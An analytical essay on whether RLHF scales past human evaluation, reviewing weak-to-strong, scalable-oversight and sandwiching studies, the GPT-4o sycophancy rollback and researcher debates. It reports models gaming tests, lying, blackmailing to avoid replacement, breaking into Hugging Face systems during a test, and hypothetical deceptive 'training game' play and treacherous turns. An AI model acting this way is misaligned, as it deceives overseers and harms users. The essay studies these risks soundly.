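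OpenAI's *Weak to strong generalization*, by Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues (2023), introduced the usual measure, the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. If the larger model reaches 70% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. If it only copied those labels, including the mistakes, it would stay at 60% and recover none.

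Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on standard language tasks when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. On reward modelling for ChatGPT answers, the larger models usually recovered only about 10%, and rarely more than 20% even when the supervisor was not much smaller. Leike, a co-author, described the reward-modelling curves as "basically mostly flat". Making the supervised model larger barely helped, although the models spanned four orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

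This is the evidence behind Leike's remark that RLHF may not scale. He expected models to be "severely under elicited", meaning that they would do much less than they were capable of. That failure is milder than the one Wen and colleagues looked for, since such a model need not mislead anyone. It performs roughly at its supervisor's level because it was trained on labels of that level.

However, small models' mistakes may be more random than human mistakes, or easier for a large model to avoid learning. A future model might also be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating those of GPT-2, because it will have been trained on so much human writing. That would make the real problem harder than the experiment suggests. On the other hand, people understand what they want from an answer in ways that GPT-2 didn't.

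Like the gold-model experiments, the reward-modelling result can't show what happens when human raters are wrong, because its "correct" labels were people's preferences.

Later work has tried to draw out a strong model's abilities without relying on weak labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which has the same first author as the QuALITY study, describes a method in which a pretrained model labels the examples itself. The method searches for labels that are consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On three tasks, including reward modelling, training on these labels worked about as well as training on the best available labels and better than training on crowdworkers' labels. The researchers also used the method to train a reward model for a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the resulting assistant did better than one trained with human supervision.

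That gives some reason to hope that models already know much of what raters would need to teach them. But the method only draws out concepts that the model already represents clearly. It can't teach a preference that the model has no reason to guess, and consistent answers can still be false. Because the method replaces human labels, RLHF in the narrow sense still has a limit even if the method succeeds where RLHF struggles. Canale, surveying the field in October 2026, still summarises the older result by saying that weak supervisors "elicit only part of a strong model's capability".

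### When the overseer falls further behind

Most of these experiments compare a few fixed pairs of judge and model. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues (2025) instead asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in capability between judge and model widens. They treated oversight as a contest between two AI models and used four games: a debate, a search for a backdoor hidden in code, a war game, and Mafia, in which players try to work out who is secretly working against the group.

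Each model had a general Elo score, based on how often people preferred its answers to those of other models, and a separate score for its skill at each side of each game. Skill at a game stayed flat for the weakest models, then rose with general ability, and levelled off once a model had mastered the game. The rate of increase could differ between the two sides. If attack improves faster than defence as models get better, overseers win less often even when the gap in general Elo between them and the models they oversee stays the same.

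They also considered chains of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. At a gap of 400 points in general Elo, where people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time, they estimated that such oversight would succeed in 51.7% of debates, 13.5% of Mafia games, 10.0% of backdoor searches and 9.4% of war games. The rates fell further for larger gaps.

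This is the most direct evidence on what happens as a model becomes more capable than its judge, and it favours the pessimists. But no person acted as an overseer, and no model was trained on the overseers' verdicts. The estimates also depend heavily on the game, and even the general Elo scores measure approval. The results show that oversight by a weaker judge can fail in a contest, but not whether supervising ordinary work is more like a debate or a search for hidden backdoors.

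Other evidence points the opposite way. Canale describes a recent preprint that gave overseers a lie detector and measured how often deception by Llama 3 models went undetected. That rate fell from 34% for a 1B model to 14% for a 405B model, assuming the detector caught 99% of lies. The trend held only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and it was sensitive to the kind of data used. Overseers may therefore do better with larger models if their detector is accurate enough and stays accurate on those models.

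Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognize bad outputs. On the models from their RLHF experiment, it did little better than guessing, although a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on models deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Giving the rater help

All these experiments weaken the judge. The direct response is to strengthen the judge, and researchers have mostly tested this by sandwiching, so named because the AI model sits between two groups of people. It is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less reliable than experts in the field. The non-experts try to get good answers with whatever help the method allows, and researchers use the experts' answers to judge how well they did.

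In an encouraging early test, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Samuel Bowman, Jeeyoon Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering hard exam questions and QuALITY questions under a time limit. Participants did much better than they did without help, and also better than the assistant alone. They could question the assistant and notice when its replies didn't make sense. But nobody had trained the assistant on their approval, so training had not pushed it to exploit their weaknesses.

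Sandwiching works only while someone can judge the outputs better than the raters can. Leike points out that it relies on paying "some kind of smarter, more expert" person for better labels, and that eventually no such person will exist. Experimenters will then have no better labels against which to measure success.

Alternatively, researchers can damage an answer on purpose and test whether a judge notices. The damaged version is probably worse, even if nobody knows how good the original was. OpenAI used this idea to train CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into the code and described them, and OpenAI then used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write helpful criticism.

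The critic missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did. Leike roughly estimated that the improvement was equivalent to using 30 times more pretraining compute. However, the test bugs were of the same kind as the training bugs, so he treated another experiment as the real test. In it, people judged whether programs were correct without running them, some with the critic's help and some without. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". Those with help did better on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

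OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports more favourable results on a different measure. People working with an AI critic, CriticGPT, caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) notes that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that a person working with it didn't outperform CriticGPT alone. People mainly helped by filtering out false alarms. That is useful, but it suggests that the AI was already doing most of the evaluation.

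Developers can also train the policy to write answers that are easier to check. Leike describes an experiment on grade-school mathematics in which researchers trained one model to write correct solutions that a small verifier model would accept. They trained a second model to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, and trained the verifier to tell the two apart. People given 45 seconds per problem also became more accurate at judging the solutions, although only the verifier had judged them during training. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions.

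Producing the easier solutions meant that the model solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike thought this was partly because of the design, which required the model to do all its thinking in the text that the verifier read. The 45-second limit again handicapped people who could have checked the arithmetic with more time.

### Who should check which answers

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a case in which the AI was already a better judge than the typical rater. They took 1,918 sentences from answers written by Gemini models and asked whether each was factually accurate. More careful human raters had supplied the correct labels. An AI rater searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed.

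Individual raters, recruited online, were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among them raised that to 80.6%. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, so having people label every sentence would have made the labels less accurate.

But the AI was weak where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people made the decision on only about 15% of the sentences. (The researchers chose the cutoff on the same sentences they used to report the result, which probably flatters it a little, but a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.)

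They then gave the raters nine forms of help with the hard sentences. The most effective was also one of the most limited: showing raters only the AI's search results and selected quotations, which raised their individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but hurt when it was wrong, because raters trusted it too much. Showing them two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, did not help.

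With evidence from the AI and a majority vote on the hard sentences, the combined system of people and AI reached 91.3%, clearly better than the AI alone. It is less clear how much of the last two points came from the evidence, because the comparison used unassisted ratings from an earlier round, and raters from earlier rounds could take part again, so some had more practice.

Assistance that helps new raters can make experienced ones less accurate. In a later round, practice had raised the accuracy of individual raters working without help from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the work by confidence reached 90.3% accuracy, which was still better than the AI alone.

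AI assistance can make raters more accurate, and a human-AI team can be more accurate than the AI alone, but neither happens reliably. In the DeepMind study, the team's advantage depended on knowing when the AI was likely to be wrong. If the model had been confidently wrong about a sentence, people would not have seen that sentence, even if they could have caught the error.

This experiment uses ordinary online raters as the weaker judges, an AI rater that is better on average, and more careful raters to supply the correct answers. That is closer to the situation pessimists describe than giving raters three minutes with a story. But nobody trained a policy on the combined ratings. Such training would reward the policy for writing false sentences that the AI rater confidently accepted, since no person would then see them. A test with a fixed set of sentences measures how good the ratings are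 only before a policy is trained on them.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which approval did not match quality in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. Users had complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

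The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the sycophancy. It published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

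OpenAI's standard evaluations before release had also shown no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to release the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

In this case real users gave the feedback and a real product changed, whereas the experiments relied on stand-ins. It is also the strongest reason to believe that the incentive can matter outside the laboratory. Chandna and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of the evidence, accept that optimizing for feedback has misled people in deployed systems, but they note that this feedback came from users and that it differs importantly from the judgements of hired annotators. A user who presses a button after a pleasant reply has no instructions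 or training, and has no reason to check the reply.

GPT-4o's sycophancy also has little to do with superhuman ability. The conversations were ordinary, and people recognized the flattery easily once they saw enough of it. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. One agreeable reply can deserve a thumbs-up even if a month of them harms the user, so someone who sees only that reply may judge it correctly and still give feedback that trains the wrong behaviour.

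## What the two sides still disagree about

Some people stop arguing about whether RLHF scales once everyone says which sense of "scales" they mean. Others agree on the meaning and still argue, mostly about how far the method will keep working and whether anyone would notice when it stopped.

### What the mix-up explains

Many people who praise the results of RLHF also expect it to fail eventually. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that RLHF "works pretty well for current models" but probably won't scale to superhuman ones, and that everyone working on it acknowledges this. "Everyone" is probably too strong, but praising RLHF's current results is compatible with expecting it to fail later, as in the LessWrong post on negative alignment taxes.

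The title of Leike's talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, can add to the confusion, because the talk is about how to supervise AI on hard tasks, not how to train larger models.

Christiano is the clearest case, because he helped create the method and never expected the simple version to be enough. He has since explained that he worked on it from 2017 to 2020 because he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to evaluate what a model does, perhaps with AI assistance, and train it towards what they rate highly. He expected basic versions of this to run into trouble, and thought they might be totally unworkable, for two reasons. The consequences of an action can be hard to evaluate, and a model might behave well throughout training and later turn on its overseers too quickly for them to respond, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn.

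Christiano worked on RLHF anyway because the more ambitious methods need the same machinery. In debate, for example, the model still has to learn from scarce and expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on such judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took no interest in what might go wrong afterwards. Work on RLHF resolved that doubt by showing that a manageable amount of feedback could teach a model something useful. This was a success in training effort, and Christiano did not take it as a sign that people's feedback would stay reliable as models improved.

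### Barnett and his critics

In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a 2023 discussion on that forum, Matthew Barnett complained that people had quietly changed what they meant by the alignment problem. His example came from a 2019 blog post by the researchers Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, in which a robot told to clean a room might break a vase because whoever wrote its reward forgot to mention the vase. Barnett imagined a robot, built between 2024 and 2029, that cleaned well, broke nothing, respected ordinary moral rules and let its owner switch it off. He thought researchers should then admit they had solved a substantial part of what they used to call the alignment problem, but he expected many of them to reply that this had never been the hard part.

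Barnett made the same argument about GPT-4. In 2019 he had found it plausible that a model of that ability would need debate or something equally elaborate before it did what people meant, avoided harmful side effects and handled unexpected ethical dilemmas sensibly. Ordinary RLHF, with a cautious supervisor designing the reward, had turned out to be more or less sufficient. He said explicitly that this didn't mean RLHF would scale to superintelligence, but he cared about how far it would get. He asked whether readers' opinions would really stay the same if they learned that it worked for an AI as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann, or 20 IQ points beyond him.

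One critic agreed that the point where RLHF breaks down is enormously important, and that people would probably be fine if it kept working up to von Neumann's level of ability. But they said they had learned little from GPT-4, because they would have predicted its behaviour correctly in 2019 from a description of its training. Clearer definitions would not have resolved this disagreement, since both people were talking about scaling past human evaluation and both expected a limit.

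Part of the thread was about who had predicted what. Another participant quoted the abstract of a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organization, which warned that a machine that understands its designers' intentions might still not act on them. That supports the critics, since GPT-4 mostly demonstrated understanding. Shah said he had worried about the kind of problem his blog post described until about mid-2019. He also advised against reading too much into posts and papers written for machine-learning researchers, because peer reviewers would object to some of the real reasons for the work.

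Christiano pointed to his own writing from before 2020, where he had repeatedly said that AI systems would become good at predicting what people would rate highly long before they became catastrophically dangerous. He worried about plans too clever for people to understand and about treacherous turns. But he shared some of Barnett's frustration, and thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had not really acknowledged how different 2023 looked from the picture in Yudkowsky's writing. On this account, GPT-4 is evidence against some pessimists' views but has little bearing on the views of others.

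### How high the limit is

Barnett cares where the limit is because it determines who has to solve the next problem. If RLHF fails below human ability, people must find a replacement by themselves. If it fails above that level, developers can first build aligned AI systems as capable as people, which can help align slightly smarter ones. Another participant said that debate and similar methods probably can't scale indefinitely either, but that a method that worked for systems somewhat smarter than people might be enough.

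Leike, by then at Anthropic, gave the strongest recent version of this argument in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He writes that developers don't have to align a superintelligence directly, which might be extremely difficult. They only need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust to do the research well. They can check its work because alignment research is their own field. And if people could have solved the problem eventually, an equally capable model could too.

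Leike's optimism rests partly on measurements. Anthropic has an AI agent put the model being tested in a difficult situation, such as acting as a shopping assistant on the dark web or facing shutdown unless it harms people, and try to get it to misbehave. Another model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released that May. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available. He was also encouraged by how simple the remedies were. After Anthropic added some examples to imitate, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model, its agents almost never did things like blackmail people.

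Leike acknowledges that alignment is still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Anthropic also spent much of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where good work is hard to define or check, and didn't make much progress. Alignment research is one of these tasks, but he argues that large parts of it have measurable goals, and that models could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

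His colleague Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), calls automating alignment research a very good plan but doubts that it lets people avoid working on the hard problems themselves. Automation will probably arrive gradually, so people may still be doing much of the research when those problems appear. The automated researcher has to be aligned too, and that might require solving some of the problems it is supposed to solve. People who haven't worked on those problems won't know what to ask of it or how well it is doing. There may also be too little time, especially if companies are racing one another.

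*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines a similar plan and finds problems even when developers have confirmed that their research agents aren't pursuing hidden goals. According to a summary by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the agents' research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Training discourages mistakes that reviewers catch, so those that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. The agents' mistakes are also likely to be unlike human ones, and some of their solutions may rest on arguments people can't evaluate. The same evaluation limit applies here, but the agents are now producing a safety assessment, and a wrong one could lead developers to release a dangerous model.

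Another concern in the summary is that agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes. A reader of Leike's essay contrasted this with how science normally works, where different groups make different errors and criticize one another, so the field corrects itself even though no single researcher has perfect judgement. A field staffed by copies of one model might lose that protection. This weakens Leike's suggestion of repeating experiments, because repetition doesn't remove errors that every copy shares. The problem is less serious for the parts of the research that have a measurable goal, provided the measurement is right.

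The idea of one limit at "human level" is also too simple, because people may lose the ability to judge proofs years before plans for experiments, or the other way round. In January 2026 Leike could say that people still understood what models produced. By October, mathematicians were struggling to read some of the manuscripts that OpenAI published. Leike's plan depends on whether alignment researchers can still judge alignment research when a model becomes good enough to do it for them.

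Some of the remaining disagreement is about how people will respond to the risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher, thinks the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% with international coordination and serious investment in safety. He describes the risk as very sensitive to how hard people try. Two people could agree on where RLHF fails and still disagree about the danger if only one of them expects governments and companies to prepare for it.

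### What the successes are evidence of

Christiano warned in 2017 that it is "easy to be too optimistic about exactly when" an unscalable method will fail. He thought researchers would find it easier to stay honest if they insisted on methods that scale. A participant in the LessWrong thread quoted the warning in reply to Barnett and suggested that the apparent success of RLHF might be bad news, because an obvious failure before models became dangerous would have forced the laboratories to develop something better.

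Still, Barnett is right that success up to some point can be evidence about what comes later. Suppose that in 2019 someone gave RLHF a 30% chance of failing before the level of GPT-4, a 30% chance of failing between there and the level of human experts, and a 40% chance of lasting beyond that. If GPT-4 then works well, that rules out the first possibility. The other two keep their ratio of 3 to 4, so this person should raise the chance that RLHF lasts beyond human experts from 40% to 57%, even though they have learned nothing specific about more capable systems.

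But someone who had given early failure only a 2% chance, and lasting success the same 40%, would now put lasting success at 41%. Barnett's critic holds roughly this position. Both can be reasoning correctly from the same evidence because they started with different expectations.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had a sharper version of this argument in the same thread. Turner complained that alignment theorists rarely bet on their views or make testable predictions. Habryka replied that he expected AI to "look great, until it explodes", as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had before it collapsed. Turner answered that a theory is weaker if it is compatible with anything that happens before the explosion, and that a rival theory that predicts the present more precisely should gain credibility when its predictions come true.

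Habryka accepted the principle but thought that his theory and Turner's predicted much the same things in the short term, so neither gained an advantage over the other. He was willing to look for bets, and said he would count it as evidence against his view if everyone was still alive in 20 or 30 years. Turner denied that their predictions were the same. He said his views about AI risk grew out of the ideas he used in ordinary AI research, which led to detailed predictions all the time.

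Turner's reasoning is correct. If a well-behaved GPT-4 was 90% likely under one theory and 45% likely under another, observing good behavior doubles the odds of the first theory against the second. If it was 90% likely under both, the odds don't change. So whether GPT-4's good behavior is evidence against a pessimist's view depends on what that pessimist expected beforehand, and few people wrote down their expectations as numbers. Christiano did in 2018, when he gave a 7.5% chance that by 2028 AI would transform society after being trained on short tasks with human feedback or cheap substitutes for it. He thought almost everyone else in machine learning would have given a lower probability.

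In 2023 he also acknowledged that he had been wrong about the importance of reinforcement learning over long tasks, which he had expected to take up most of the computing power and make alignment harder. Developers then began using far more reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and a reader later asked him whether he had been less wrong than he thought. A forecast can seem refuted for a few years and then seem plausible again, so we should be cautious about anything that seemed settled by GPT-4.

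A more recent debate, about Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Opus, was also over how much good behaviour should change people's minds. One participant objected that the model had made people too optimistic, when none of the core problems, such as long-horizon training and work beyond human supervision, seemed to have been addressed. Another agreed that those problems were unsolved, but thought good behaviour had generalized from training better than one might have expected in 2022. The first strongly agreed that this was true for Anthropic. The second put the change at about one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds. Going from even odds to two to one is a real change, but it isn't enough to move a committed pessimist very far.

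Hubinger avoids part of this difficulty by dividing the danger into separate threats and asking which have been tested. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that pretraining alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He lowered the figure to 1–5% after models became much larger without this happening. He had also given 10–15% to the threat that reinforcement learning would bring out a misaligned character already latent in the pretrained model, and 20–25% to the threat that training on long real-world tasks would create agents that seek power. He thinks developers have faced the second threat only in an easy form and had barely faced the third by late 2025, because they had done little training on such tasks.

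The third threat he describes could begin with a company that wants an AI to run a business for years. A model that gathers resources and influence will tend to do better at that. With enough such training, the model may become a consistent agent with long-term goals of its own. An agent like that has a reason to behave well during training, since otherwise its developers might change its goals. Once it does behave well for that reason, rewards based on results no longer shape its goals. This argument doesn't depend on raters making mistakes, since even perfect judges of behaviour would reward the agent.

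One reply to Hubinger was that people already have evidence about the hard parts. Capable AI has turned out to behave in fairly human ways, not with the ruthless optimization that older arguments had led people to expect. This is evidence against those arguments, but weaker evidence against Hubinger, who says that the models of 2025 still mostly draw on characters from pretraining and expects that enough long-horizon training would change this.

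### Whether anyone would notice

Everything so far assumes that RLHF is working whenever it appears to work. Barnett asked his critic to predict specifically when it would fail, adding that "at superintelligence" would be a disappointing answer. The critic expected failure in "highly situationally aware, highly agentic opaque systems". A situationally aware model knows it is an AI in training and understands what its developers are looking for. An agentic system pursues goals over many steps, and an opaque one reasons where people can't read it. The critic thought GPT-4 was opaque but not very agentic, and perhaps moderately situationally aware.

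They also didn't expect the failure to look like the ones on Barnett's list. A system like that would be too intelligent to follow a request literally when the result would be obviously foolish. If they are right, GPT-4's good behavior is little evidence about this danger, and a more dangerous model might behave even better.

The critic cited Ajeya Cotra, who sets out the reasoning in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a model, Alex, that is creative, good at planning and aware of its situation. Alex's trainers make systematic errors, so a deceptive action sometimes earns more reward than an honest one. Training pushes Alex to earn as much reward as it can, and Alex understands its trainers well enough to know when deception would earn more. Its best policy while people are in control is to "play the training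 game", which means appearing safe at all times while manipulating people when that earns more reward, so a rater would see only the good behaviour.

Christiano takes the danger seriously but considers it a completely open empirical question whether deceptive models of this kind will emerge despite simple precautions. He says the existing arguments make it plausible but can't justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%. The argument also assumes that training produces a model that actually pursues reward, rather than one that just has habits that happened to earn it. Turner is among those who reject that assumption.

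The misbehaviour that developers have found is mostly crude. Leike lists several cases from models trained with heavy reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, o3 told many lies, and most of these early models would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. In 2025 he was worried enough to write an internal memo about it, which he now says didn't age well. An optimist would say this is how the process ought to go, because the problems appeared, people saw them, and fairly simple training reduced them.

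Hubinger finds the same kind of evidence less reassuring. Developers could fix these problems because the models hid them so badly, often writing their bad intentions into reasoning that people could read. He expects stronger models to hide problems better, partly because they will be better at deception, but also because they can play different characters. A weak model may imitate the villainous computers of fiction because it can play them well. It would play a real superintelligence badly, so training wouldn't favour that character. A stronger model could play one convincingly, and if the superintelligence it imagines is misaligned, its misalignment should be much harder to catch than blackmail.

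Models may also behave well because they recognize a test. Leike reports that Anthropic examined the internals of Opus 4.5 to estimate how much this mattered, then found and removed a set of training data that had made the model unusually alert to being tested. The finished model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned. If it had behaved well mostly because it recognized tests, one would expect its behaviour to get worse as it became less aware of them. Leike concludes that test awareness has a fairly minor effect, but says he can't speak for other companies' models. This is probably the best evidence the optimists have on this question, although it comes from the developer and depends on methods that might miss a subtler kind of awareness.

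Hubinger also hopes to look inside models. A more capable model may get better at pretending to be aligned, but he sees no fundamental reason why it should get better at not thinking about the pretence. If he is right, people might be able to read its intentions even when its behaviour doesn't reveal them. Results so far are uneven. In the reading and programming experiment described earlier, a probe of internal activity did little better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead people.

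Christiano responds to the objection that RLHF hides problems by training away behaviour that looks bad and leaving behaviour that only looks good. He suggests that researchers can still expose failures deliberately, either by training models without RLHF or by giving a model a weak overseer and having a stronger one check the results. RLHF even makes it easier to produce realistic examples of misled overseers. This approach works well for mistakes that a better judge can recognize, but it helps less with Cotra's Alex, who might work out that the stronger overseer was watching.

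### What "RLHF" refers to

People also disagree about which version of RLHF is supposed to fail. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who compiled a long list of problems with RLHF, distinguishes two versions, following a suggestion by the researcher known as davidad. "Vanilla" RLHF is the plain method, as used in the original ChatGPT, proposed as an alignment plan by itself. "Broad" RLHF is a component that larger plans can use. Segerie considers the vanilla version insufficient and the broad version potentially useful, and he presents his list as problems the broad version ought to solve.

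Even when optimists and pessimists both mean scaling past human evaluation, they can use "RLHF" to refer to different methods. Christiano thinks that many of the proposed repairs keep the structure of RLHF, since they still train a model on expensive evaluations of its actions. Debate and similar methods build directly on RLHF, and he regards them as plausible for mildly superhuman systems. When he says that simple RLHF may be unworkable, he is criticizing the simple method in the hope of saving the broader one. An optimist who replies that raters will have AI assistants has also switched from the simple method to the broader one, perhaps without noticing.

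The meaning of "RLHF" can be ambiguous even within one essay. In a recent online dispute about whether AI is likely to kill everyone, a critic attacked an essay's idea that normal amounts of RLHF could align a powerful system. The essay's defenders said that "RLHF" stood for current safety training in general. Someone else substituted other techniques for the word throughout the essay and found that this reading didn't consistently work. They therefore thought it was fair for the critic to address RLHF itself, and generous to discuss training on AI feedback as well.

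A narrow definition makes it hard to say what RLHF has achieved. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about this after ChatGPT's release. Habryka thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and so was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, and that ChatGPT was much easier to try. He expected that training the model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. He said comparisons showed real but modest differences when OpenAI used imitation for one version of its model and RLHF for the next.

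Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for its hostility to users. Outsiders guessed that it had been trained without RLHF, and he took its behaviour as a sign that imitation was not an adequate substitute. But the chatbot also searched the web, and some users filled the search results with material to provoke it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either. Christiano still thinks RLHF is valuable, but he says people overestimate how differently models behave with it than they would with other training developers could have used.

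RLHF's effect is even harder to isolate in current assistants, because developers now also train them on AI feedback, where a model compares answers according to written principles, and on tasks that software can check. Anthropic's remedy for blackmail and similar behaviour combined examples to imitate, reinforcement learning and synthetic reward data, and Leike doesn't say how much each contributed. The result supports his claim that current methods can keep models aligned as reinforcement learning grows, but it isn't evidence that human raters' preferences alone would have done so.

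Pessimists need the same caution when they attribute failures to RLHF. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. An interest in scoring could come from training on automatically checked tasks, where a model can be rewarded for finding a flaw in the check without any human rater's approval. It could also have other causes, and METR's conclusion doesn't show which stage of training produced it.

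Even situational awareness, which the pessimists' argument about hidden failure depends on, may come mostly from training other than human feedback. In the debate about Claude 3 Opus, one participant said that reasoning of this kind increased most in OpenAI's models during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. If that is typical, a model could already know how to tailor its behavior to its raters when plain RLHF begins. The raters would then face the danger Cotra describes even if their feedback had done nothing to create it.

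## Experiments that would bear on each claim

Experiments can test all three claims about scaling, but evidence for one often has no bearing on the others. The table lists each claim as optimists state it.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it | Would not bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF scales in model size | With one recipe at every size, the gain over the same model before RLHF holds up or grows | The gain disappears or becomes a loss in larger models that still have room to improve | A large RLHF model beating a small one, since it may have been better before RLHF too |
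| RLHF scales in training effort | True quality keeps rising with more comparisons, samples or steps | True quality levels off or falls even though accurate raters keep judging fresh answers | A reward-model score that keeps rising; a gain from switching to a larger policy |
| RLHF scales past human evaluation | True quality rises on work that the raters judge badly | Approval rises on that work but true quality doesn't, although training on correct answers would have raised it | A high win rate with the same raters; gains on work that is easy to check; a plateau with accurate raters |

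A high win rate is consistent with both sides of the dispute. If people prefer a new model's answers 85% of the time, they may be judging well, or the model may have learned to mislead them.

### Crossing model size with rater strength

Researchers could separate the effect of policy size from that of rater judgement by training policies of several sizes with raters of several skill levels, in every combination. The simplest version has a small and a large policy, one group of raters who can tell right answers from wrong ones on the chosen tasks, and another group who mostly can't. The researchers train each policy separately on each group's preferences, with the same prompts, number of comparisons, reward model size and training algorithm. They also need an answer key, which they withhold from the raters and the reward model. Before and after training, they record how often the raters approve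 of the policy's answers and how often the answers are right.

Researchers should then repeat the experiment on easier and harder tasks, since raters can judge badly if they lack skill or if the task is hard. If the results depend only on how well raters judge, experts on a hard task and novices on an easier one should produce similar results when their false positive rates are similar. The policy's starting accuracy would also have to match, because a harder task produces more wrong answers that the policy could learn to make convincing.

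Two additions would help explain a failure. Training each policy directly on the answer key would show how much it could have learned from a perfect judge. Varying the number of comparisons would show whether a shortage of data caused the failure.

The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the change that RLHF produces in approval and then in true quality, in percentage points.

| Pattern | Small policy, strong raters | Large policy, strong raters | Small policy, weak raters | Large policy, weak raters |
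|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size helps everywhere | +8, +6 | +12, +10 | +7, +4 | +11, +8 |
| Size helps only where raters can judge | +8, +6 | +12, +10 | +7, +2 | +7, +2 |
| Size widens the gap where they can't | +8, +6 | +12, +10 | +7, +2 | +16, −3 |

The results with strong raters are identical in all three rows, so a study that used only strong raters, or only work its raters could easily check, couldn't show which row was true. With weak raters, moving to the larger policy adds four points of true quality in the first row and nothing in the second. In the third row it lowers true quality by five points, while approval rises by another nine. Someone who saw only the approval figures would take the bottom right cell for the best result in the table.

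Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Here the interaction is the effect of size on true quality with weak raters minus the effect with strong raters. It is 0 in the first row, −4 in the second and −9 in the third.

An interaction near zero would weaken the diagnosis that the two sides are mostly talking past each other. Model size and rater ability would still be different quantities, but results about one would carry over to the other, and optimists could fairly cite gains on checkable tasks as evidence against the evaluation limit. A large negative interaction would mean that those gains don't carry over. The effect of model size would then depend on the raters' ability, so the claim that "RLHF improves with model size" would be incomplete without specifying the raters.

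Some interactions are only artifacts of the measurement scale. Approval can't exceed 100%, so a policy that starts at 95% can't gain ten points, however persuasive it becomes. The researchers would want tasks on which every policy's approval starts well away from both 0% and 100%.

### How close the experiments of 2026 come

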